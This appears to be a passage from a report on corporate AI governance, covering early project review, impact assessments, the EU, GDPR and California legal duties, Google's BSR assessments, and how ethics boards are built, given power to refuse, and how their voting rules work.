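Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, found a similar problem in US public agencies. Teams often left questions about data and technical limits until late, when they had invested in an idea and were reluctant to consider others. One developer recalled being asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The developer's team tried to talk the leadership out of it because they could see, even without a finished model, that it would wrongly flag many people for intrusive investigations and produce more referrals than staff could handle.

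The guidebook is for use before an agency commits itself. Kawakami and colleagues developed it over eight months with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. It contains 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on the organisation's ability to look after the system. Most are open questions, so that nobody can treat them as a compliance form. For one question, people imagine that the tool works perfectly and then consider what new problems it might cause elsewhere. This question would have suited the retailer, because accurate forecasts would have given it less reason to fix its shifts.

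An agency using the guidebook would go through four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the people who should discuss them. A session on data may need only technical staff, while one on social and legal effects should include frontline workers and lawyers.
2. The group discusses a selection of the questions. For goals and intended use, the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52. The facilitator notes disagreements and anything the group lacks the knowledge to answer.
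3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any remaining tasks and the main counterarguments.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments and explains what it will do about them.

An early version required the group to agree before moving on. Participants thought this was impractical, so the report records disagreement instead. Some frontline workers wanted to meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing, because they would find it daunting to object in front of managers. Junior engineers at a company will probably find it daunting too.

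Nobody had tested the guidebook in real decisions when the paper came out. Its process also takes a lot of time, so a company could use it only for projects that triage has already selected. Kawakami and colleagues expect at least some of it to suit high-risk uses in industry, such as healthcare and lending, though few companies would willingly publish a report on a product they hadn't announced.

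A more basic limit of early review is that there is no system to test yet. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, it found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user hadn't asked for. The team made the filters stricter and accepted that they would block some harmless pictures. Reviewers could hardly have predicted the problem from a proposal. An early committee may also reject a useful idea because of a harm that testing would have ruled out.

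Testing matters most when the claimed benefit depends on accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before it realised that the system had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. By then MiDAS had affected hundreds of thousands of people. A trial on past cases could have revealed the problem before launch.

The best arrangement is to review serious projects twice, with different questions each time. At the idea stage, before anyone has much to lose, the committee can settle three of the four questions proposed earlier, because they don't require a working system. These are what the system is for, whether people can refuse it or get a decision changed, and what the company would do without AI. The fourth, whether the system does what its makers claim, has to wait for a trial. At the early review, the committee should write down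 which trial results would stop the project, because it will be under pressure to lower the standard once the results are in.

A small release can provide some of the missing facts. Microsoft offered Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. A pilot helps only if the company is willing to end it. Its participants are also already exposed to whatever the system does.

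### Letting software do the sorting

Microsoft already automates part of its triage. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements. Meta planned to go much further. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined nearly all new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and had to approve a feature before it could go out to users.

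Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but according to the documents the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

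Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

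Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller answer in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write the rules, for example on deleting data, and software applies them. A person handles any issues that the software flags or the rules don't cover.

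These accounts differ less than they seem to, since Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The important disagreement is over who notices that a project falls outside the rules. If that depends on how the team describes its own product, a risky project with a routine description may never reach a human reviewer.

Meta has since continued to automate its risk reviews. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes. The following March, Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the company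 conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and that AI does a first pass in most cases. It fills in documents and scans proposals for problems, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

Some of this automation makes sense. Software applies rules consistently, and it can warn engineers while they are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks. But Protti offers no figures on how many risks the new system misses. If it handled 20,000 reviews a year and wrongly cleared half a percent of them, that would be 100 projects.

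Automation works less well for legitimacy review than for privacy compliance. Software can check a proposal against a list of barred uses, or flag that it closely resembles one the committee has already decided. It can't reliably flag a product with a new purpose that shouldn't exist, because nobody has written a rule for that yet. A company can safely let software send projects to full review and attach standard requirements. It should not let software clear a project that has hit a trigger, or let the product team decide whether its own project needs a human reviewer.

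### Systems that never reach triage

Triage usually begins when engineers propose to build something, so it can miss a system that the company buys. For example, a human resources department might subscribe to a tool that scores job applicants. In 2026 Microsoft reported that its internal rules included, for the first time, a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications. Before deploying an application, teams must check whether it counts as a sensitive or restricted use, and restricted uses cannot go ahead. They also record the application's intended uses and known limitations in an internal registry.

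Buyers should do the check before signing the contract, while they can still walk away or demand changes. A toolkit from the research institute Data & Society (2026) recommends using impact assessment as early as the request for information, when a buyer is still asking suppliers what they offer. The simplest safeguard is to have the finance department refuse to pay for software that isn't in the inventory, so that few purchases skip triage.

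It is harder for a company to control what customers do with its products. Microsoft's programme covers custom systems that its own staff build for customers, of which nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. But Microsoft may never review a similar system that a customer builds alone on its general platform. For those systems, the company relies partly on its contracts. Its code of conduct for AI services forbids social scoring, for example, and its sales staff have guidance against selling general-purpose AI for uses that EU law prohibits. A supplier can use a contract term to cut off a customer only after it finds out what the customer is doing. For its riskiest capabilities, a supplier can ask customers to describe their intended use before giving them access, and triage those descriptions too.

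Products also change after approval. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the company put its 365 Copilot assistant through a Sensitive Use review when it gained a memory of past conversations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a wider move towards governing systems throughout their lives, because an agent's risks can change as it interacts with users and other systems. A company can do this by sending a product back to triage whenever it gains a new source of personal data, a new group of users, the ability to act without asking, or a role in decisions about people.

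A system's use can change while its code stays the same. A shop might install software to plan its shifts, and a manager might then start using the software's attendance records to choose whom to dismiss. A release process won't catch this because no engineer has changed anything, so the company has to ask the system's owner from time to time what people are using it for. Gradual change is just as easy to miss, since each update may be too small to trigger a review. Reviewers should compare the current product with the version the committee approved, not with last month's.

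## Preparing the impact assessment, and what the law requires

Reviewers can compare a product with the version they approved only if someone wrote down what that version was for and whom it would affect. The impact assessment should include this information. It is a written analysis of a system's purpose, the people it affects, its likely harms and its alternatives. The project team usually drafts it, and the committee usually works from it. Busy committee members are unlikely to refuse a project for a reason the assessment leaves out.

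### What a refusal needs on paper

An assessment that could support a refusal needs six things:

- The purpose, described as a change for particular people. The retailer in the earlier example could write "rejects applicants who are likely to leave within a year, to save on training".
- The people affected, including those who never use the system. The users of hiring software are recruiters, so a team that interviews only its users will never hear from a rejected applicant.
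- Evidence of benefit, compared with what happens now. The reader should be able to tell a trial result from a supplier's claim or a guess.
- The harms that would remain if every mitigation worked. For the retailer, one is that applicants can't contest the forecast.
- The alternatives, including doing nothing, in enough detail that one of them could win. For the retailer, that means estimating how many resignations it would prevent by fixing its shift patterns.
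- An explicit option not to proceed, with the best reasons for taking it.

The people who want the project approved are poorly suited to write the last three parts. A company can assign them to someone with no stake in the launch and let the project team reply in the same document.

Two recent research projects include parts of this list. Under the scoring guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a team scores lower if it considered no simpler alternative without AI, or explored the alternatives only superficially. A separate item covers whether the system outperforms those alternatives. This separation is sensible because a team can compare the options thoroughly and find that the AI system performs worse. Under the scoring guide in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a very good or excellent assessment should end with a clear choice, "recommend or reject".

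### Microsoft's template

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), which anyone can download, has five parts: the system, its intended uses, its adverse impacts, its data and a summary. For each intended use, the team explains how the system will solve the problem and lists the stakeholders, along with the potential benefits and harms to each. The team also rates how proven the technology is, how complex the task and setting are, and how much control people keep. The part on adverse impacts covers restricted uses, known limitations, predictable failures, misuse and the Sensitive Use triggers.

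Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), which accompanies the template, asks teams how people solve the problem today, why the system would be better than other approaches, and what evidence will show that. These questions would help a reviewer who was considering a refusal, because a team with no good answers gives the committee a reason to stop. The guide's examples of systems unfit for their purpose include one that treats pictures of people smiling as a measure of emotion and another that is supposed to make a process more efficient, though nobody has evidence that it does.

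Microsoft's impact assessment template has no question about whether the company should build the system. Teams start by explaining "what you're building". The summary has a row for each harm, with one column for the relevant goal in Microsoft's internal standard and another for ideas about mitigation. Neither column is meant for a harm that has no remedy. The template tells teams to discuss any remaining harms with colleagues and potential reviewers, and the guide tells them to develop mitigations for those too. At the end, reviewers sign to confirm that the document drew on different kinds of expertise within the team, but their signature doesn't record a view on whether the project should exist.

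The guide works through an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The team recognises that every use it has thought of is sensitive and sends the system for review. It also identifies a serious risk that the model will reduce access to beds for patients on low incomes. Such patients may have gone home early in the past because they couldn't afford to stay, so the model may predict short stays for people like them. The guide proposes comparing the system's performance between groups and reconsidering the design if there are disparities. Insurers might also refuse to pay for stays longer than the prediction, which the guide lists under "unsupported uses", meaning uses the team isn't designing or testing for. A legitimacy review would also need to assess how likely insurers are to do this and whether the supplier could stop them.

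The retailer's hiring system would get similar treatment. The guide's hiring example is a system that favours men, and the mitigation it lists is to evaluate and modify the system. The retailer's team could promise the same for its fairness gaps. The stronger objection is that the retailer shouldn't reject people based on a forecast they cannot rebut. The team could include this in the table of harms, but would then have to find a mitigation for it.

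The template is only one part of Microsoft's process. The company's Sensitive Use reviewers can raise the question themselves, and Microsoft told the G7 in 2025 that impact assessments, testing and other exercises help it decide whether deploying a system is appropriate in a given context. The timing is also good, because teams must secure any required approvals before development begins. They then update the assessment at least once a year, as well as when they add an intended use and before each new release stage. Another company could adapt the form fairly easily by adding a column for harms that will remain and a final choice to proceed, proceed under conditions, do more work or stop.

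### The international standard

In May 2025 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, usually known as ISO/IEC 42005. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. In *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm CMS describes the standard as a process standard that doesn't require certification.

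One main part covers how to run assessments: when to do them, who is responsible, how to report the results and who approves them. The other covers what to write down. According to *Impact Matters!* (2026), this includes the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, misuse, the effects on the people concerned, and technical information about the data and algorithm.

ISO/IEC's final draft, from January 2025, counts anyone who believes that a decision affects them as an "interested party", and lists labour representatives among the people who could contribute. It also recommends reviewing the assessment before a company changes a system's users, data or location. But it defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process for considering impacts on individuals, groups and societies, so a company can consider an impact and still go ahead with the system.

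The standard deals with refusal only indirectly. A company should set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and CMS says the company must document what happens when a use crosses one, including any escalation or extra review. It should also specify who signs off. A company could write a power to refuse into these steps, but no heading in the standard or in the draft's example template concerns alternatives or a decision not to proceed. The draft also lists a company's appetite for risk and its competitive landscape among the factors that can shape its process. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance even if only one had a committee with the power to reject a system.

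Most toolkits for responsible AI are also written for teams that have already decided to build. Chappidi and Singh observe that work on the problems of AI development tends to focus on reducing risks that could appear after deployment, and less on whether to pursue a system at all. They warn that a fairness evaluation may not reveal or fix a mistake in how the team framed the problem. The Situate AI Guidebook is an exception because it is meant for use before an agency commits to a system. A company that bases its review process on the more common toolkits will probably build better systems but rarely decide against building one.

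### Legal duties and their dates

The law requires some companies to carry out assessments, but each duty covers only certain organisations or kinds of data.

| Duty | Who must assess | When it applies | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | From 2 December 2027 | The organisation reports the result to a regulator but needs no permission |
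| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 35 | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people | Since May 2018 | If the risk stays high, the organisation must consult the regulator, which can ban the processing |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law whose use of personal data poses a significant risk | Since January 2026, with time until the end of 2027 for existing activities | The business must record whether it will go ahead |

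Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. The assessment describes:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

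The list doesn't include evidence of benefit, alternatives or the question of whether to go ahead. A bad assessment doesn't by itself forbid use. Regulators can still act against dangerous systems under other parts of the Act, and the Article 5 prohibitions apply whatever an assessment concludes.

The duty also falls on organisations that use a system, rather than on those that develop it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 27 therefore applies too late to inform a developer's decision to build. It doesn't apply to the retailer either. The retailer's hiring system is high-risk, but a private shop that recruits its own staff isn't providing a public service.

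As Orrick notes, the duties for systems such as hiring and credit tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, EU legislation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, but Article 27 doesn't cover these systems. Systems in use or on the market before their start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company therefore has an incentive to launch before the start date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

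The same amendments reduce the paperwork. The European Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, to help organisations comply. Organisations may also refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment that already covers the same issues. This avoids duplicate work, but it could encourage a company to reuse an analysis of personal data where the main harm has little to do with data.

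Data protection assessments are more closely linked to refusal, and the 2026 changes to the AI Act didn't postpone them. Under the GDPR, a company must do one before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk. This includes extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people, so a retailer in the EU would have to do one for its hiring system. The company describes the processing and its purposes, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Where appropriate, it also seeks the views of the people concerned. Judging necessity means considering alternatives, because processing is hard to call necessary if a less intrusive method would do.

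If the company can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that by six weeks, and can prohibit the processing. But the company first judges for itself how much risk remains, and if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it doesn't have to consult the authority.

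In the United States, California's rules come closest to requiring a go or no-go decision. Under these rules, the goal of a risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit the processing of personal information if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. The business must document whether it will start the processing. The rules cover automated decisions about jobs, so they would apply to a large retailer that used them to hire in California. The retailer would still weigh its own benefits against risks to other people, which biases the decision towards approval.

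Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to do yearly impact assessments of the high-risk systems they use. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. Several other states, including Virginia and Connecticut, require data protection assessments for some kinds of profiling.

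### Do assessments change what companies do?

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst doubts that assessments will do much at first to change companies' decisions. He points out that regulators depend on companies to carry out the assessments, because only the companies have the necessary information and expertise. This gives companies a lot of discretion, which they are likely to use to serve their existing concerns, especially avoiding liability and making a profit. A duty to think about social harm can then become routine compliance work, in which staff complete the form to show that the company followed the procedure.

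Later evidence is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues including Selbst, reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that the work had become more professional and routine, and that companies had adopted more toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but that practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations. The review recommends that regulators put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". But 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so this research is much better evidence of what practitioners experience than of whether an assessment changes a decision.

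Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues raised a different problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, the measures assessors use to represent those harms. Whoever defines the impacts decides which harms the company has to answer for. If the retailer defines impact as the difference in rejection rates between groups, its assessment could be careful and honest and still not mention that the system discourages workers from leaving a bad employer. Metcalf and colleagues want the people who face the harms to help decide what counts as an impact.

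Selbst partly defends assessments. Even if they don't make companies reduce harm early, they create records that regulators can learn from, even when compliance is imperfect. They may also help to change the industry's culture over time. Inside a company, a required assessment gives worried employees a reason to ask awkward questions, and sometimes a lawyer or compliance officer who will back them. The value of these records is a good answer to the complaint about routine compliance, because even a form completed reluctantly may show what the company knew. It is a weaker answer to Metcalf and colleagues, because the records won't include a harm that nobody defined as an impact. To record such harms, a company would have to let affected people add them to the assessment in their own words, without the project team's approval.

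### Two assessments for Google

Google has commissioned human rights assessments from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility. Two of them had very different results.

In 2019 BSR assessed a tool that Google Cloud wanted to sell to media companies for recognising celebrities in film and television. The tool could help a studio search its archive, but a customer might also use it to track people. Google approved its release with conditions. Only approved customers could use the tool, and only on professionally produced material. It could recognise only people on a list that Google controlled, and celebrities could ask Google to take them off. The intended customers still wanted the product under these conditions. Google credited the assessment with shaping both the product and the policies around it.

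The other assessment concerned Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The news site The Intercept, citing a confidential internal document, reported in 2025 that Google knew before signing the contract in 2021 that it wouldn't be able to fully monitor how Israel used the technology. BSR advised Google to withhold machine-learning and AI tools from Israel because of such risks. Google apparently didn't follow this advice. The Intercept reported in 2022 that training material for Israeli government users covered Google's machine-learning tools, including face detection and software meant to infer emotions.

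Google, however, says that Nimbus is for Israeli ministries that use its commercial cloud and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the work isn't aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence services. This doesn't address the internal document's concern that Google would have trouble finding out whether the customer kept to the terms.

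Two cases can't show why Google adopted one set of recommendations and not the other, but following them would have cost it very different amounts. Google could accept the limits on the celebrity tool and still make the sale. Withholding AI tools from Israel would have meant leaving out part of what a government customer wanted from a very large contract. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the contract prevented the suppliers from denying service to particular government bodies, so Google's best chance to act on BSR's advice was before it signed.

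## Setting up the review body and giving it power to refuse

BSR could advise Google to keep AI tools out of the Nimbus contract, but it had no authority to delay the signing. Many review bodies are also advisory, meaning management may ignore their conclusions without breaking the law or the company's own procedures. A review body has binding power if a project it refuses stays stopped unless a named higher authority formally overrules the decision. An override is management's decision to proceed against the review body's conclusion.

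A committee whose decisions are formally binding can still be weak, for example if the head of product chooses its members. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss these design choices for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They focus mainly on large-scale harm and doubt that one design suits every company, but most of their options would apply equally well to a bank or a retailer.

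### Inside or outside the company

Because the members of an internal body are employees, they can find out about projects early, and they know whom to ask and how the company really works. But senior management can disband an internal body at any time, and members who give unwelcome answers may damage their careers. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding.

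An external body is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can oblige the company to follow its decisions and set penalties if it doesn't. The body still can't physically prevent a launch, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. It also depends on the company for much of its information. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give an outside organisation this much power.

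Meta gave its Oversight Board the power to make binding decisions about whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, it was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. It has no comparable power over whether Meta should build a product.

Being outside the company doesn't guarantee independence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that developers use internally, suggests an oversight board, which could be made up of outside experts. It warns that the board may still fail, depending on its authority and on who can disband or overrule it.

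A company can also have both an external advisory board and an internal ethics committee, as the software maker SAP does, according to *SCOR* (2025). For most companies, an internal committee with two or three voting members from outside is probably most practical. The employees can keep up with the cases, and the outsiders can object without risking their jobs.

### Membership, appointment and removal

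Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, legal and ethical expertise. Most of the boards they list have roughly 10 to 20 members. A larger board can handle more cases and include more points of view. A smaller one reaches agreement more easily, but one member's conflict of interest does it more harm. Senior members are especially useful on an advisory body, because executives are more likely to listen to them.

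People affected by the company's systems may notice harms that experts miss. A shop worker on the retailer's committee, for instance, would probably have known that people were quitting over last-minute shift changes. Such members need a vote, because otherwise the committee can hear their objections and approve the project anyway.

The members also need enough time. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, had an external ethics board that held only two official meetings a year. That may be enough to advise on strategy, but a committee that met so rarely couldn't decide the 330 cases a year in the earlier triage example.

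A company's directors can appoint the review board's first members themselves or set up a separate committee to do it. Schuett and colleagues usually favour a committee, because a bad first choice can destroy the review board. Google closed an external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, partly because of protests over two of its members.

They also say that a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members. Otherwise, the company can gradually change the board's direction by replacing critics with friendlier people. A self-appointing board can become insular, although fixed terms help. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

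Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. According to Schuett and colleagues, it should never be possible to remove a member for the substance of a decision.

### Reporting line, information and budget

A review body that reports to the head of product needs that person's permission to refuse their projects. Schuett and colleagues recommend a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. Directors can replace executives, but many work part-time and rely on management for information. A separate report from the reviewers lets directors compare the two accounts.

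Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reports to a Responsible AI Council, which is led by the company's president and its chief technology officer and holds quarterly oversight meetings. The council's members are senior executives from every part of the business, including engineering and sales. They have the authority to change a product, but they also run the businesses that want to launch it. The company's responsible AI leaders also regularly brief a board committee.

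A reporting line can lose its value without changing on the organisation chart. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" to describe ethical oversight that still exists formally but has little influence on decisions. After comparing Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, Frimpong blames competitive pressure, which shortens reviews and makes it harder for ethics staff to escalate concerns. The comparison relies on company documents, public statements and reports on governance problems, so it can't show what would have happened to a particular product under less pressure. But it suggests that anyone judging a review body could usefully ask whom reviewers can call if they object the day before a launch, and whether that person can delay it.

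The project team supplies most of the information, and it may exaggerate the benefits or hide a serious problem in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend checking several sources against each other. They consider internal auditors and outside assurance firms the most objective, and note that whistleblowers' reports may be too negative. Reviewers can also attend project meetings, where they may hear about problems before anyone writes them down. The charter should give reviewers the right to see any document about a project and to pause the review deadline until it arrives, so that a team can't win approval by answering slowly.

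A review body may need money for its members' time, research and outside experts. If the company sets the budget each year, it can punish the body for an unwelcome decision by cutting its funding, without giving the decision as the reason. Meta reduced this risk by funding the Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year, through a trust that it paid several years in advance. A small internal committee doesn't need a trust, but the directors could fix its budget for three years and require their own consent for any cut.

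### What eight review boards were allowed to decide

Few researchers have described how these boards work in practice. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. All worked with AI or data science, eight in companies and three each in universities, government and nonprofit organisations. Eight of the 17 described a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Five of those boards could decide whether a project went ahead, and the other three had no decision-making power.

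| Sector | How the board decided | How it measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Government | No decision power | Not specified |
| Technology | No decision power | Not yet settled |
| Health | No decision power | Not specified |
| Health | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Not yet settled |
| Health | The co-chairs decided | Registered tools, reviews and their outcomes |
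| Finance | Consensus | Overdue findings that still needed resolving |
| Finance | Consensus | No public failures |

All five boards with decision power were in health or finance, where companies were used to regulation and already had procedures for managing risk. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that fitting AI review into existing procedures was important to its success. A bank that already requires independent approval of its lending models can extend the rule to other algorithms, while a software company may have to persuade engineers to accept a new kind of check.

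The boards also differed in scope. Both finance boards and two of the health boards covered every algorithm. The health board without decision power reviewed projects only when developers asked.

One interviewee said that in finance, low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complicated ones took two weeks to a month. A full review at one health organisation could take more than a year if the tool worked with patients' electronic records. Five boards relied on volunteers. One interviewee said it was hard to get volunteers to finish reviews on time because their main jobs came first.

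Four interviewees worked at organisations where one person had authority to approve algorithms, in three cases alongside a board. A single decision-maker is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. But interviewees worried that one person would know too little, have too much to do or have a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement would collapse when that person left.

Nobody could say what level of performance would count as success. The measures in the table are also poor guides to whether a board can refuse. The number of approvals is highest when a board approves everything, and a bank with no public failures may have a good board or may have been lucky. Only one board's list, which includes review outcomes, would clearly record a refusal.

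Hadley and colleagues looked for people likely to have practical experience of responsible AI, so finding eight boards among 17 interviewees is weak evidence of how common boards are. They chose technical staff over managers, who might have known more about what happened after a board gave its view. They also didn't collect employers' names, so two interviewees could have described the same board. The interviews took place before negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and practices may have changed since. Above all, the study didn't compare how often the different boards stopped projects, so it can't show whether giving boards the power to decide led to more refusals.

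### How the voting rule changes the result

A rule requiring a "unanimous vote" is ambiguous, because a single member can stop a project if approval must be unanimous, but can keep it going if refusal must be unanimous.

How often a committee stops projects depends heavily on how many objections its charter requires, even if its members' opinions stay the same. Suppose a committee has five members, and each independently has a 0.3 probability of objecting to a project. If one objection is enough, the committee stops about 83% of projects (1 − 0.7^5). If all five members must object, it stops about 0.2% (0.3^5).

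The table also shows results for members who can partly tell sound projects from bad ones. Here each member has a 0.6 probability of objecting to a bad project and a 0.1 probability of objecting to a sound one.

| Objections needed to stop a project | Each member objects with probability 0.3 | Bad project (0.6) | Sound project (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 47% | 91% | 8% |
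| Three | 16% | 68% | 1% |
| Four | 3% | 34% | Under 0.1% |
| Five | 0.2% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

With these figures, a simple majority lets through nearly a third of the bad projects. Letting one member stop a project catches almost all of them, but it also stops four in ten sound projects. Requiring two objections seems a good compromise, although the best rule depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad project than to reject a sound one. A company could let one objection stop a system that might ruin someone's life and require two for everything else.

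The assumption that members vote independently is unrealistic. Members read the same impact assessment, so if it omits a harm, they will probably all miss it. They also hear each other speak, and few junior employees will object after a vice-president has praised the project. In the extreme case where all five always vote the same way, the committee stops 30% of projects under every rule in the first column, and having five members adds nothing. Collecting written votes before the discussion would preserve some independence.

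The rule can also discourage objections, because a member who knows that one objection will end a colleague's project may keep quiet about a doubt. Rocket launches avoid some of this pressure by making refusal routine. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that every station reports in turn before a launch and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, so nobody has to win an argument. Refusal is also easier because a delayed rocket can usually fly another day. A refusal in a legitimacy review may be final, which makes it harder for one person to insist on it.

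Absences can also count in a project's favour. If refusal needs a majority of all ten members, it takes six votes even when only seven people attend, so two supporters are enough to save the project. If refusal needs only a majority of those present, four votes are enough. The charter should also say that a project stays on hold when the committee can't reach a decision, because otherwise a divided committee approves it by default.

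### The argument over binding power

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics processes need what it calls institutional veto power, a protected authority to stop a harmful use. The paper is about military uses of research, and many of its examples concern universities, but much of the argument also applies to companies. When a project passes through many hands, everyone can say somebody else should have stopped it. Organisations that hold back lose money to competitors that don't. A thorough ethics file can also make people feel they have dealt with a problem when the decision hasn't changed.

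Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the problem of many hands with a small mathematical model. Suppose *n* people share responsibility for a decision, and *α* is the probability that each additional person coordinates with the rest. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six people and an *α* of 0.95, that is 0.774/6, or about 13%. The model assumes that a binding veto raises this to 100%, so it shows what a working veto would achieve but gives no evidence that a veto would work. In its treatment of competition, the model also assumes that the veto holds everyone to the same level of restraint, but one company's committee can't stop a competitor from taking the contract.

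The best precedent Sahoo and colleagues offer is the research ethics board, which they credit with preventing abuses like those at Tuskegee. But US law backs those boards, while a company's committee has binding power only if the company grants it.

Binding power also changes what happens when nobody acts, which may be its most useful effect inside a company. If executives are too busy to reply to an advisory body's objection, the project launches. A binding objection stops the project until the people who want it persuade someone senior to take responsibility for restarting it.

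Opponents reply that executives should make these decisions because they are accountable for the company. Regulators, courts and shareholders can hold them to account for launching a harmful product or failing to launch a useful one. Committee members usually face no such accountability. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) cites the Software Alliance, an industry group, for the view that company leadership should be accountable for go or no-go decisions. Schuett and colleagues note that the law may also limit how much of its authority a company can hand over. This is a strong argument against giving a committee the last word, but a weaker one against binding power as defined here, because a named higher authority can still overrule the committee.

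A veto may also encourage evasion. A team has more reason to hide problems from a committee that can end its project than from an adviser whose objections it can ignore. The team might, for instance, split the product into parts that each look harmless. Management can evade a veto as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company could grant a power to stop projects and then define the triggers so narrowly that nobody uses it. Checks at triage make evasion harder, but they can't remove the motive.

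The power to refuse can also make reviewers too cautious. If the company blames reviewers for every harmful product they approve but never for a useful one they refuse, refusing is the safe choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They recommend judging reviewers by whether they considered the evidence and answered objections, not by how the product turned out. They admit this only reduces the problem.

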